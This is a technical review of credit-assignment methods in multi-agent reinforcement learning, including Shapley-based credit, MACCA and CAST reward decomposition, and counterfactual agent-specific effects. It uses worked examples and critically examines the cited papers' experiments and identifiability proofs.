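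Zhao and Xie compared MACA with six other methods on eleven StarCraft tasks, with five training runs per task. On SMACv2, a benchmark with more randomness, MACA won 63–79% of battles, 17 to 35 points more than the best competitor on each task. COMA never won more than 7%. They also removed parts of the baseline and measured the win rate in per cent:

| Baselines used | 5 marines against 6 | 10 protoss units on each side |
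|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| Without the single agent | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| Without the related group | 75.0 | 52.5 |
| Without the whole team | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Whole team only | 79.2 | 55.8 |
| Related group only | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Single agent only | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Combining the baselines helps. The single-agent baseline is nearly useless by itself, but removing it from the mixture lowers performance by 9 to 14 points. The attention-based critic accounts for little of the gain, since MACA with only the whole-team baseline performs about as well as MAPPO.

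It is less clear that MACA works by recognising which agents depend on each other. Its critic ends in a layer that is linear in the agents' action probabilities, which reduces the computation needed for the averages. As described, such a critic can't represent how the effect of one agent's action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. In the crate game, its best fit would add 5 for every push and predict 12.5 when all three agents push. A version with a more flexible final part scored slightly lower on one task and 11 points lower on the other, so this limitation apparently didn't hurt MACA on those tasks. Zhao and Xie criticise Shapley methods for the computation they require and for losing symmetry through sampling, but didn't include one in their experiments.

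### Skill and luck in one agent's actions

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide credit across time. Its "players" are the successive actions of a single agent, and none of its experiments involves a team. The method is still relevant here because it calculates coalition values in a simulator, under explicit causal assumptions, instead of taking them from a critic.

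The method records a run, then replays it, replacing the actions at some steps with draws from a default policy, which in training is the agent's own policy. As long as the state and action match the record, the simulator reuses the recorded outcome. Once they differ, it draws a new one. The drop in return is the value of the replaced actions, and the Shapley formula divides it among them. Reusing outcomes keeps chance events the same in both versions of the run, so luck cancels out in the comparison.

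One test game, SkillLuck, lasts 100 steps. The first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines this at the second step, and nothing the agent does afterwards matters. If the agent acts at random, and we ignore discounting and added noise, the credits are:

| Run | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|
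| Skill branch, win | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, win | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, loss | −0.25 | 0 |

The last action correctly gets credit only on the skill branch. The first action gets more credit for a lucky win than for a skilful one, and its credit on the luck branch is zero only when averaged over lucky and unlucky runs.

These results rest on the assumption that the random noise for each combination of state and action is independent of the noise for every other combination. Li, Lee and Bareinboim point out that this doesn't restrict which environments the method can handle, because every Markov decision process has a causal model of this kind. But other causal models fit the same process and give different counterfactuals.

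In the earlier example, A and C pushed while B saw A's choice and rested. If A had rested, the team would have earned 0 with one version of B and 10 with the other. Under the independence assumption, B would flip a new coin, and the team would earn 5 on average. The choice among these models doesn't affect the average effect of an action, but it can change who gets credit for a particular run.

The assumption also limits how much noise cancels. The paper illustrates the cancellation with a return of 100U + X, where U is a coin flip and X is the action. If the coin stays the same, changing X from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 to the return. However, the published algorithm draws a new reward whenever the action at that step changes, so it would flip the coin again and the noise would remain.

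In the experiments, the method trained PPO with these credits in place of the ordinary rewards:

- In SkillLuck without added noise, several existing methods did as well or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 on every reward, the new method beat them all.
- In a game where only the first of 100 actions matters, with noise of standard deviation 10, it succeeded in every run. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, succeeded in about 58% and ordinary PPO in about 5%.
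- In a "combination lock", where the agent must choose correctly up to 25 times in a row, it was the only method that still worked beyond 10 steps. Every run started with one recorded success, and the method also needed a replay scheme that favours actions with high credit.

The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and each replay takes as much computation as another run. It saved enough runs to make up for the replays in the first two games but not in the lock. All of these games are small, and Li, Lee and Bareinboim leave tests on standard benchmarks such as Atari to future work. For a team, every action of every agent would be a player, so 8 agents over 100 steps would mean 800 players.

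### The default action changes the answer

The credits of 10/3 each and of 5, 5 and 0 depend on "rest" being the default action. The table below adds two other defaults, "push" and an action drawn from each agent's own policy, where every agent pushes half the time.

| What happened | Default "rest": A, B, C | Default "push": A, B, C | Own policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three push | 10/3, 10/3, 10/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |
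| A and B push, C rests | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 10/3, 10/3, −5/3 |
| Only A pushes | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −5, −5 | 5/3, −10/3, −10/3 |

All nine divisions satisfy the axioms, which determine how to divide a total but not which default to compare it with. Anyone who uses Shapley values to decide which agent deserves credit has to justify the default separately.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim accept this and treat credit as relative to a chosen default policy. In their example, an agent in a small maze has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. If the default is random behaviour, nearly every step gets similar credit, because each one is necessary. The steps after the door get almost none if the default policy already walks towards the goal but ignores walls and keys. The credit then goes to fetching the key, opening the door and moving around the first room. Both answers are useful, as long as whoever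 reports the credits also states the default policy.

### Coalitions that never occur

Shapley values depend on what would happen if several agents changed their actions at once. A well-trained team may never do this, so the critic has to extrapolate. The problem is worse than for COMA, which changes only one action at a time, because a typical comparison under Shapley weights replaces about half the team's actions.

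The default in Shapley Counterfactual Credits, a vector of zeros, adds to the difficulty. If the critic receives actions in the usual one-hot form, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest, this vector doesn't represent any action. The critic isn't trained on such inputs, so its prediction may not reflect what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Li and colleagues argue that comparing one agent at a time is insufficient because cooperating agents aren't independent units. The crate game supports this. When all three agents push, we can only see that the pushes mattered by considering rounds in which at least two of them rest. Drawing the default actions from the agents' own policies keeps these hypothetical rounds closer to actual play, and we can run them in a simulator instead of guessing the results. But if the policies have become nearly deterministic, the default actions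 almost always match the real ones, and redundancy is again hard to detect.

### A fair share can be a poor learning signal

In the version of the crate game where each push lowers the team's reward by 1 and B and C always push, A should rest, since the team then earns 8 instead of 7. With "rest" as the default, A's Shapley value is 0 for resting and 10/3 − 1 = 7/3 for pushing. An agent that picks the action with the highest credit, as in Shapley Counterfactual Credits, will push. A difference reward would be −1 for pushing and 0 for resting, which correctly favors resting.

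A's share of 7/3 is fair under the axioms, since all three agents did the same thing and the team earned 7. But A needs a measure of what its own choice changes, and a share of the total also reflects coalitions in which B or C rests.

A credit of zero also does not mean that an action had no effect. If each push subtracted 10/3 from the reward, A's push would lower the reward by 10/3 when A switches first or last and raise it by 20/3 when A switches second. The average is zero, even though the push changes the reward in every coalition. This contradicts a theorem in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that every action with an effect gets non-zero credit. The proof does not account for positive and negative contributions cancelling.

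The same paper responds to worries about learning mainly with another theorem, which states that dividing the reward according to Shapley values preserves the best policy. Its proof shows that the average update is unchanged if we score every action by the sum of all the credits in the run. In the example with a cost of 1, that sum is 7 when A pushes and 8 when it rests, which is correct. The proof doesn't cover scoring each action by its own share, which is how a team would normally use the divided reward.

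Using each agent's own policy as the default works better, at least when agents act simultaneously and independently. On average, it then makes no difference whether a teammate keeps its real action or draws a new one, so A's average credit for an action equals that action's average advantage. In the original crate game, with everyone pushing half the time, A gets 2.5 on average for pushing and −2.5 for resting, and the difference of 5 equals A's average effect.

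These credits are also less noisy than COMA's. With exact coalition values, the average update to A's policy is 1.25, the same as with COMA, but its variance is 0.17 instead of 1.6. The Shapley value partly averages over what the teammates might have done, so A's credit depends less on what they happened to do in that round. Sampling only a few coalitions or having errors in the critic would reduce this advantage.

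Shapley values can also explain a trained team's behaviour, as in *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025). A credit share that would mislead a learning agent may be acceptable for this purpose, because it isn't used to update a policy.

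## Recovering hidden individual rewards from recorded team play

A Shapley method divides one team reward among the agents. A different approach assumes that each agent earned its own reward and that the log records only the sum, as the team reward. If we could recover these hidden rewards, each agent could learn from its own, as in single-agent reinforcement learning.

In *MACCA* (Multi-Agent Causal Credit Assignment), Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) try to recover hidden individual rewards in offline learning, where agents learn from a fixed log and can't experiment. The equations, scores and proof discussed here come from their 2023 preprint.

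### The network and its masks

MACCA models the reward with a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph that shows which variables at each time step depend directly on which others. The nodes are the components of the joint state (one agent's horizontal velocity, for example), the components of the joint action, one hidden reward per agent, and the team reward. Arrows run from states and actions to the hidden rewards, and from every hidden reward to the team reward. In equations:

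rᵢ = f(mᵢˢ ⊙ s, mᵢᵃ ⊙ a, i, εᵢ)

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

Here s and a are lists of numbers describing the state and actions of the whole team, and εᵢ is noise. The masks mᵢˢ and mᵢᵃ are lists of 0s and 1s, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A 0 in a mask removes a variable, and a 1 stands for an arrow from that variable to agent i's reward. In one navigation task, three agents each have 18 state numbers and 2 action numbers, so each agent gets a state mask with 54 entries and an action mask with 6. The masks include teammates' variables, so A's reward may depend on what B does.

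Two neural networks estimate the unknown parts:

1. The structure predictor reads the joint state, the joint action and an agent's number, and outputs that agent's masks. It produces new masks at every time step, with entries that can lie between 0 and 1.
2. The reward predictor reads the state and actions with these masks and outputs an estimate, r̂ᵢ, of the agent's reward.
3. Training adds up the estimates for all agents and compares the total with the recorded team reward. The loss is (R − Σ r̂ᵢ)² + λ₁ Σ‖mᵢˢ‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖mᵢᵃ‖₁, averaged over the log. The last two terms add up the mask entries, so training tends to close entries that don't improve the prediction.
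4. When the program assigns rewards, it sets mask values below a threshold of 0.1 to zero.
5. In the data for agent i, r̂ᵢ replaces the team reward, and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the result.

Any algorithm that learns from rewards can do the last step, and Wang and colleagues use three. Independent CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the log. OMAR adds to CQL a search for better-coordinated actions, and ICQ is designed to avoid errors from extrapolating beyond the log. All three move agent i's value estimate toward r̂ᵢ plus the discounted value of the agent's next step. The agent needs only its own observations to act, but fitting the rewards requires a log of the full joint state and every agent's actions.

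### Scores on particle tasks and StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested MACCA on three particle tasks, in which agents move around a plane, and on four StarCraft II maps. In the particle tasks, three agents cover three landmarks without colliding, three predators chase a faster prey, or four agents chase two faster adversaries. The logs came from random, half-trained or expert teams, or from the replay buffer of a team still in training. The table shows some of the results for OMAR. Particle-task scores are scaled so that a random team scores 0 and an expert team 100, while the StarCraft figures are win rates.

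| Task and log | OMAR, team reward | OMAR with MACCA |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, expert | 44.7 | 111.7 |
| Navigation, random | 22.9 | 32.8 |
| Predator-prey, expert | 99.9 | 111.0 |
| Predator-prey, medium | 57.4 | 87.1 |
| 5 marines against 6, expert | 44% | 73% |
| 5 marines against 6, medium | 14% | 20% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots, expert | 18% | 75% |
| Mixed team of 10 (map MMM2), expert | 10% | 69% |

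The preprint makes 69 such comparisons across all tasks, logs and algorithms, and the average is higher with MACCA in every one. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, because each setting had only five training runs in the particle tasks and three in StarCraft. For example, OMAR's 44.7 in navigation has a standard deviation of 46.6. But a method with no real effect would be unlikely to produce a higher average in all 69 comparisons.

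MACCA also beat credit assignment methods designed for online learning. SHAQ, which uses Shapley values, won at most 10% of battles when applied directly to a log. That isn't a fair test of an online method, so Wang and colleagues also combined SHAQ with CQL. On expert logs from the easiest map, SHAQ with CQL won 79% of battles and MACCA with CQL won 88%. On the map with five marines against six, they won 10% and 63%.

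In the most useful experiment, OMAR learned the navigation task from the true individual rewards. It scored 114.9, 3 points more than with MACCA's estimates, so the estimates were almost as good for learning as the true rewards, at least in this task.

The close match in scores is limited evidence that the method recovers the true individual rewards, for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues took the individual rewards from the simulator, added them up, and stored only the total, so the assumption of a sum was true by construction. Second, they compared the resulting policies rather than the rewards, although they had both the true and estimated rewards. Similar scores show that the estimates were useful, but many different reward functions lead to the same behavior.

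### How much the masks contribute

With five marines against six and an expert log, OMAR won 44% of battles from the team reward. Several versions of MACCA then changed only how the masks worked:

| Masks | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All entries set to 1 | 38% |
| One learned set for all time steps, with threshold | 50% |
| New masks at each step, no threshold | 66% |
| New masks at each step, with threshold | 73% |

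Splitting the team reward without masks didn't help. Most of the gain came from letting the masks change at every step. This is a problem for the causal interpretation, because a task's causal structure normally means a fixed set of arrows.

The state penalty, λ₁, also had a large effect. In the navigation task, MACCA with OMAR scored 69 with no penalty, which left 72% of state entries open, and 112 with λ₁ = 0.007, which left 13% open. Raising λ₁ to 0.05 reduced the open share only slightly, to 10%, but the score fell to 76. At 0.5, only 1% stayed open and the score was 59. The last two scores have standard deviations of about 35, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little, but the penalty evidently needs tuning.

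The action penalty mattered much less. For λ₂ between 0 and 0.5, the final scores were between 108 and 112, and nearly all action entries in the mask ended up open. If these entries include teammates' actions, as the definition of the mask suggests, each agent's estimated reward could depend on what every agent did.

### One total, many splits

Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that the log determines the masks and the reward function uniquely. In plain words, their proposition assumes that:

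- the log contains the joint state, all actions and the team reward;
- the hidden rewards really do add up to the team reward, with independent noise added to each;
- once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else tells us more about it, except the variables that it affects (the Markov condition);
- variables are independent in the data only when the graph implies it, never because two effects happen to cancel (faithfulness).

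Suppose that two agents' rewards may both depend on one variable, x, and that the team earns 4 when x = 1 and 0 when x = 0. When x = 1, the hidden rewards could be 2 and 2, 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or even 104 and −100. The four assumptions allow all of these splits, and a longer log can't distinguish them because they give the same total in every round. Independence tests can show that the team reward depends on x, but not whether it does so through the first agent's reward, the second's, or both, because the individual rewards weren't observed.

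The proof appears to get around this with a penalty. It models each hidden reward as a weighted sum of known functions, adds up the agents' rewards, and fits the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a constant times the sum of squared weights. Ridge regression always has exactly one solution, so the proof concludes that the data identify the weights. But the solution would be unique even for a log containing a single round, because the penalty selects one of the many answers that fit, without providing evidence that it is the true one.

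In the example, the ridge regression used in the proof would split the reward into 2 and 2, since 2² + 2² = 8 is less than 4² + 0² = 16. The penalty that MACCA uses in training counts open mask entries, so it is lower for 4 and 0, which needs one open entry, than for 2 and 2, which needs two. The training loss would therefore give the whole reward to one agent, but it doesn't determine which one. Both methods would be wrong if the true split were neither equal nor all to one agent.

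One line in the proof could rule out the ambiguity if read literally, because it allows arrows to an agent's reward only from that agent's own state and action. The variable x would then belong to one agent, which would get the full 4. If no variable affects two agents' rewards and the log contains enough variation, the split is unique apart from constants, such as adding 1 to A's reward and subtracting 1 from B's. These constants are harmless if every run has the same length. But the method doesn't include the restriction that would make the proposition work. The model in the main text and the network that Wang and colleagues train both have masks over every agent's variables.

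Imposing it would also have a cost, which the crate game shows. Suppose everyone pushes half the time, and consider three ways to split the team reward:

| Split | Error in the total | Open action entries | What the agents learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the whole reward, B and C get 0 | none | 3 | A from the team reward, B and C from nothing |
| Each agent gets a third of the reward | none | 9 | the shared reward, scaled down |
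| Each agent gets 5 for its own push, minus 5/6 | 2.5 in every round | 3 | the average effect of a push, 5 |

The last split follows the restriction and is the only one of the three that separates the agents' contributions. But because the crate needs two pushes, no sum of separate contributions can match the reward exactly. This split therefore has the highest MACCA loss of the three. The split that gives everything to A has the lowest, and giving everything to B or C would do equally well.

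In practice the preference between the first two splits is weak. Wang and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.007 for expert logs, so six extra open entries add only 0.042 to the loss. The networks' starting weights and the details of the optimiser may matter more. MACCA may work as well as it does in the benchmarks because training tends to find sensible splits in tasks where agents mostly earn their rewards separately, but the proposition doesn't guarantee this.

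### When the true individual reward is the wrong signal

Even perfectly recovered individual rewards could lead agents to lower the team's total reward. Suppose A can take a resource that is worth 1 to A but would have been worth 3 to B, so the team loses 2 when A takes it. MACCA can represent the effect on B, because B's mask may include A's action. But A learns only from r̂_A, which rises by 1, so A learns to take the resource. A difference reward with "leave it" as the default would be −2, which would discourage A from taking it.

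An individual reward shows which agent received the reward, but credit is supposed to depend on whose action changed it. The two match only if agents have little effect on each other's rewards. They seem to match in the navigation task, where OMAR did far better with the true individual rewards than with the team reward. In a task where one agent's job is to help the others score, learning from individual rewards could teach that agent to stop helping.

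### CAST: one number for a whole episode

*A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a medic to illustrate the limits of treating the team's reward as a plain sum of individual rewards. Attackers may depend on the medic to succeed, but the damage they do doesn't divide naturally between them and the medic. The paper's method, CAST, doesn't use a plain sum. It also handles a harder kind of log, in which the team receives a single return at the end of an episode, so credit has to be spread over time steps as well as agents.

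RUDDER, a single-agent method from 2019, redistributes a delayed reward by analysing what each step contributed to the return. *TAR2* (2025) points out that RUDDER depends on accurate return predictions and doesn't extend naturally to teams, where the method must also identify each agent's contribution. *STAS* (2023) divides the return across both time steps and agents. It trains a model to output an approximate Shapley value for each agent at each step, and minimises the squared difference between the episode's return and the sum of these values.

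CAST assumes that the return arises in four stages:

1. Each agent has a hidden reward, rₙ = fₙ(Cₙ ⊙ s, aₙ, εₙ), where the mask Cₙ selects components of the joint state and aₙ is the agent's own action.
2. A function g mixes the agents' hidden rewards into the same number of transformed rewards. The function may be non-linear but must be invertible, meaning that one could work back from the transformed rewards to the originals.
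3. The transformed rewards add up to the team reward for that step.
4. The team rewards add up to the episode's return, if we ignore discounting, as Zhang and colleagues do.

If g leaves the rewards unchanged, this reduces to a plain sum. The agents learn their policies from the estimated rₙ.

CAST's mixture lets A's action affect every transformed reward, which removes the advantage of having each hidden reward depend on only one agent's action. With a plain sum, switching A's action in a given state would change only A's hidden reward, so data on individual steps could show how that reward depends on the action. Only the parts that depend on the state alone could still be shifted between agents without changing the sum.

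### What CAST can recover

Zhang and colleagues state that the masks are identifiable if g is invertible, again under the Markov condition and faithfulness. Each hidden reward is identifiable only up to an invertible transformation, such as its logarithm. For a single number, such a transformation is generally monotone, meaning it always rises or always falls as the true reward rises.

The published sketch of the proof has two steps. The first recovers the transformed rewards from the data, and the second undoes the mixing with non-linear independent component analysis (ICA). ICA is a classical method for recovering hidden signals from mixed recordings, such as individual voices picked up by several microphones. As *CaRiNG* (2024) explains, such results rest on assumptions about the hidden signals, for example that they are mutually independent. Teammates' rewards often aren't independent,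 because the agents react to the same state.

The first step has the same problem as MACCA. ICA starts from several recordings, but here the log contains only one number per episode, and the transformed rewards are as hidden as the originals. If x and y are two agents' transformed rewards, then x + y/2 and y/2 have the same total as x and y, and we can recover x and y from them. The new pair would therefore fit the log equally well and satisfy the condition on g. Invertibility alone allows more splits than a plain sum does, so another condition would have to exclude the alternatives, and the sketch doesn't specify one.

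Spreading the return over time adds another ambiguity. In the gate game, an end-of-episode return of 10 could mean that A earned 10 for opening the gate, or that B and C earned 5 each for what they collected afterwards. Both explanations fit every episode. A learns to open the gate under the first explanation, but under the second its own reward is always 0, so it has no incentive to open it.

Even if the proposition is correct and we recover each reward up to a monotone transformation, we still need to know whether that transformation is increasing or decreasing. In the crate game, A has two actions, so we would know only that pushing and resting have different rewards for A. A reward of 1 for pushing and 0 for resting is a monotone transformation of 0 for pushing and 1 for resting. An agent trained on the reversed version would learn to rest, and if all three did, the crate would never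 move. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the direction can be wrong, and their second proposition covers only the increasing case. Choosing the right direction requires outside knowledge, such as one situation where we know which of the agent's actions is better.

Contrary to the second proposition, learning from an increasing transformation of the true rewards is not, in general, equivalent to learning from the rewards themselves. Suppose one policy earns 4 in each of two steps and another earns 1 and then 9. The totals are 8 and 10, so the second policy is better. If we take logarithms first, the totals are log 16 and log 9, so the first policy ranks higher. The ranking also reverses for a choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 1 or 9. An increasing transformation preserves the order of single rewards, which is enough for a one-step choice without randomness, but reinforcement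 learning adds rewards up and averages them. In general, the only transformations that preserve the ranking of policies are multiplying by a positive number and, when runs have a fixed length, adding a constant.

The published evidence for CAST is thin so far. Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the particle tasks and variants of them, and show pictures of learned masks, but their extended abstract contains no scores. The abstract of the full paper, for a conference in August 2026, names only the same environments. The first proposition assumes that the state is available in training, but in these experiments it isn't, so the agents' observations are used instead. MACCA was also tested on the particle tasks, with a plain sum, so testing CAST on a task where a plain sum fails, like the crate game or the medic's, would be more informative.

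### What the masks explain

Both papers present the masks as explanations of how agents earn credit. In MACCA's navigation task, the state masks at first kept almost every entry, then narrowed to those that mostly give each agent's distances to the landmarks. This makes sense because the reward depends on those distances. The masks also dropped the communication entries, which the task doesn't use.

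A mask entry describes how the fitted model uses a variable, which can differ from what would happen if someone changed that variable. One reason is that some variables are redundant. In the navigation task, the joint state includes every agent's position and the distances between agents, which follow from the positions. A model can predict collisions from either, so a closed entry for position doesn't mean that moving an agent would leave its reward unchanged. Redundancy also breaks the faithfulness assumption. The rule in MACCA's proof removes an arrow between two variables whenever they are independent given some set of other variables. Once the positions are known, the distances add no information about the reward, so the rule would remove the arrows from the distances to the reward even if collisions depend on them.

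A zero in one of MACCA's step-by-step masks doesn't guarantee independence, even within the fitted model. The structure predictor computes the masks from the full joint state and all actions. If it sets the entry for B's action in A's mask to zero, a change in B's action can still alter the other entries and, through them, A's estimated reward.

The team reward is easier to interpret than the individual rewards that make it up. Since the reward at a step depends only on the state and the actions, we can use a model that predicts the team reward well from them to estimate how changing one action would affect it, as long as the log covers the alternative actions. We could check this estimate by changing the action in a simulator, but that wouldn't confirm that the change belongs to A's hidden reward and not B's, because the simulator normally returns only the team reward. The masks also leave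 out effects that arrive later, such as the reward for opening the gate.

The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used are an exception, since the particle simulator computes individual rewards. One could change each variable in turn, see which agents' rewards change, and compare the results with the masks. Wang and colleagues instead judge the masks by whether they look reasonable. This is a much weaker test, especially since several different sets of masks could look reasonable and fit the log equally well.

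## What would have happened in one particular run

MACCA and CAST each fit a model to a whole log. After a failure, though, we may want to know whether that particular run would have gone better if one agent had acted differently. An average effect isn't enough to determine this, because the result also depended on chance events in that run.

### Inferring the noise and replaying the run

As in the crate game, we infer the noise from what happened, change one action, and replay the run with the same noise. The record usually doesn't determine the noise exactly, so we infer a range of possible values and replay the run with many samples from that range.

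Suppose a model draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1. A normal push moves a crate if U is at least 0.3, and a harder push moves it if U is at least 0.1. An agent gives a normal push and the crate stays put, so U was below 0.3. A harder push would have worked if U was between 0.1 and 0.3, so the chance that it would have worked in this run is two-thirds. This is lower than the 90% average for harder pushes because the failure is evidence that this crate was difficult to move.

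*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that we can write any partially observable decision process in this form, with each random step as a fixed function of its inputs and some independent noise. It also proves that counterfactuals, averaged over all runs, give the ordinary effect of the intervention. In the example, a normal push works in 70% of runs. A harder push would have worked in all of those and in two-thirds of the other 30%, for a total of 90%. Counterfactuals therefore divide an average effect among individual runs, but many different divisions have the same average.

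### Why data and experiments may not settle the answer

An agent can push a crate along a left or right route, and each works half the time. In one model, a coin flip decides whether the whole floor is icy, and in the other it decides which route is icy.

| Coin | Whole floor: left, right | One route: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | works, works | works, fails |
| Tails | fails, fails | fails, works |

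Under both models, each route succeeds half the time, so an experiment that tries one route per round can't distinguish them. If the agent goes left and fails, the right route would have failed too under the first model but succeeded under the second. If each route had its own independent coin flip, as *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* assumes, the right route would have succeeded with probability 1/2. To find out which model is correct, we would have to push the same crate along both routes in the same round.

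We can restart a simulator with the same random numbers and change the action, but the answer depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates this with four possible outcomes. The real action leads to them with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the alternative action with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome and checks which interval a random number falls in.

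Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and with the alternative action the same number gives outcome 3. If the programmer had used the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number would give outcome 4. The two programs have identical probabilities for every action, so we could not determine from any data they produce which order is right.

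Bareinboim and colleagues propose an experiment that can answer some counterfactual questions. The experimenter interrupts an agent just before it acts, records the action it intended, and only then chooses the action it carries out. This measures how an action performs in situations where the agent would have chosen another, which ordinary observations and experiments can't generally determine. It doesn't help with the icy floor, because there we need to single out the rounds in which the left route failed, and the failure comes after the action.

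We can at least calculate how much the probabilities leave open. If the real action fails with probability f and the alternative succeeds with probability q, then after a failure the chance that the alternative would have succeeded is

between max(0, (q + f − 1) / f) and min(1, q / f)

This follows from a result in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025). For the two routes, both probabilities are 1/2, so the range is 0 to 1 and the averages rule nothing out. If the right route worked 90% of the time, the range would be 0.8 to 1, which is narrow enough to be useful.

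### Noise monotonicity

To get a single answer, we have to add an assumption. The one chosen by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, is noise monotonicity. Each variable has its own noise number, and the analyst puts the variable's possible values in some order. The variable is noise-monotonic if a larger noise number never leads to a lower value, whatever the inputs:

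if u₁ < u₂, then f(inputs, u₁) ≤ f(inputs, u₂)

If "fails" ranks below "works", low noise numbers must mean failure on both routes. Each route fails half the time, so both fail whenever the number is below 1/2. This is the model in which the whole floor is icy. The one-route model violates the assumption because raising the noise number would change one route from failing to working and the other from working to failing.

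When there are only two outcomes, noise monotonicity always gives the lower end of the range above. If the right route works 90% of the time, the chance that it would have prevented the failure is 0.8. The assumption therefore gives a conservative estimate of the chance that a different action would have prevented a failure, at least over a single step.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce any environment probabilities and agent policies. The assumption of noise monotonicity is therefore widely applicable, but data on how often things happen can't refute it. It does restrict how the outcomes of different actions are related. For example, it rules out a pair of drugs where each cures exactly the patients the other doesn't.

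With three or more outcomes, the analyst also has to know the right order. Both programs in Oberst and Sontag's example are noise-monotonic, each for its own order, and they still give different answers. Oberst and Sontag prefer to assume counterfactual stability, under which the outcome doesn't switch to another one unless the other has become more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. Replacing the real action with the alternative leaves outcome 2 at 25% and lowers outcome 3 from 30% to 25%, so stability forbids a switch from 2 to 3. Noise monotonicity with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 requires that switch, so two assumptions that both sound reasonable can contradict each other about the same run.

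### Effects that pass through other agents

Changing one agent's action also changes what its teammates do later. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override the AI. The AI suggests treatment C and the patient dies. If the case were replayed with the AI suggesting treatment E, the patient might survive. That wouldn't show that E is the better treatment, because the clinician may have overridden it with one that worked.

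An agent-specific effect measures how much of an action's effect passes through chosen agents, called the effect agents. It compares three versions of the run, all with the same noise:

- In the first, the agent takes the alternative action and everyone responds naturally.
- The second is the run as it happened.
- In the third, the agent keeps its real action. The effect agents take the later actions they took in the first version, and all other agents take their later actions from the real run.

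For a set N of effect agents, a run τ and an outcome Y, such as the team reward, the effect is

ASEᴺ = E[Y in the third version | τ] − Y in the real run

Suppose A acts first in the crate game, B copies A, and C always pushes. In the real run A and B rested, so the team earned 0. If A had pushed, B would have too, and the team would have earned 10. In the third version, with B as the effect agent, A still rests but B pushes. B and C then move the crate, so the effect through B is 10.

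Real environments are random, so Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate the effect by sampling:

1. Draw values for all the noise variables that are consistent with the recorded run.
2. Replay the run with the alternative action and write down what the effect agents do.
3. Replay it again with the real action, the effect agents' written-down actions and everyone else's recorded actions.
4. Note the outcome, repeat (100 times in the experiments), and subtract the real outcome from the average.

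Noise monotonicity makes the first step simple. If the recorded transition covers the interval from 0.25 to 0.5, the program draws a number from that interval. The estimate is unbiased if the model has the right probabilities and order for every variable, the noise variables are independent of each other (which excludes hidden confounders), and the log contains the full state and every agent's actions.

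### How the estimates held up

Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the true causal model of their first test environment, Graph, so they could check the answers. Six agents move through columns of three nodes, going up, down or straight, and succeed if two of them end up at each of the final nodes. From 500 failed runs, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They then computed each action's effects through every possible group of other agents.

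The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the model's figures for how often agents act at random were off by up to 0.05. Using the wrong order for the actions could cause large errors, as the example with four outcomes suggests. The exact reverse of the correct order did little harm, which Triantafyllou and colleagues found interesting. It should do none, because reversing the order flips all the intervals and the same outcomes still overlap. Any remaining error probably came from sampling.

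The second environment is based on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. The patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. The eight possible treatments are combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. In each round, the AI recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts or replaces it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier. To give the clinician a reason to intervene, Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities, so it recommends vasopressors too rarely.

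The experiment varied how much the clinician trusts the AI and collected 100 failed runs at each level. This gave 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of survival by at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. An analyst who looked only at total effects would have concluded that the AI should have recommended something else, but would have missed that in many of these cases the change would have helped largely because the clinician would have reacted differently.

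As it should, the effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. A comparison measure based on the older idea of path-specific effects stayed above zero even then, because it leaves the alternative treatment in place and so counts the treatment's direct effect on the patient as the clinician's.

Nobody knows the true causal model for the sepsis simulator, only its probabilities, so Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the analysis with five randomly chosen sets of orders. They saw the same trends each time. This supports the averages over thousands of actions more than the result for any one patient, for whom a different order might still give a different answer.

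### Splitting an effect between agents and states

An action can also affect the outcome without changing anyone's behaviour, as when a drug works directly on the patient. A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits the total effect of an action into a part that passes through all agents' later actions and a part that passes through the states. The first part includes later actions by the agent whose action we change, since it may also act differently afterwards.

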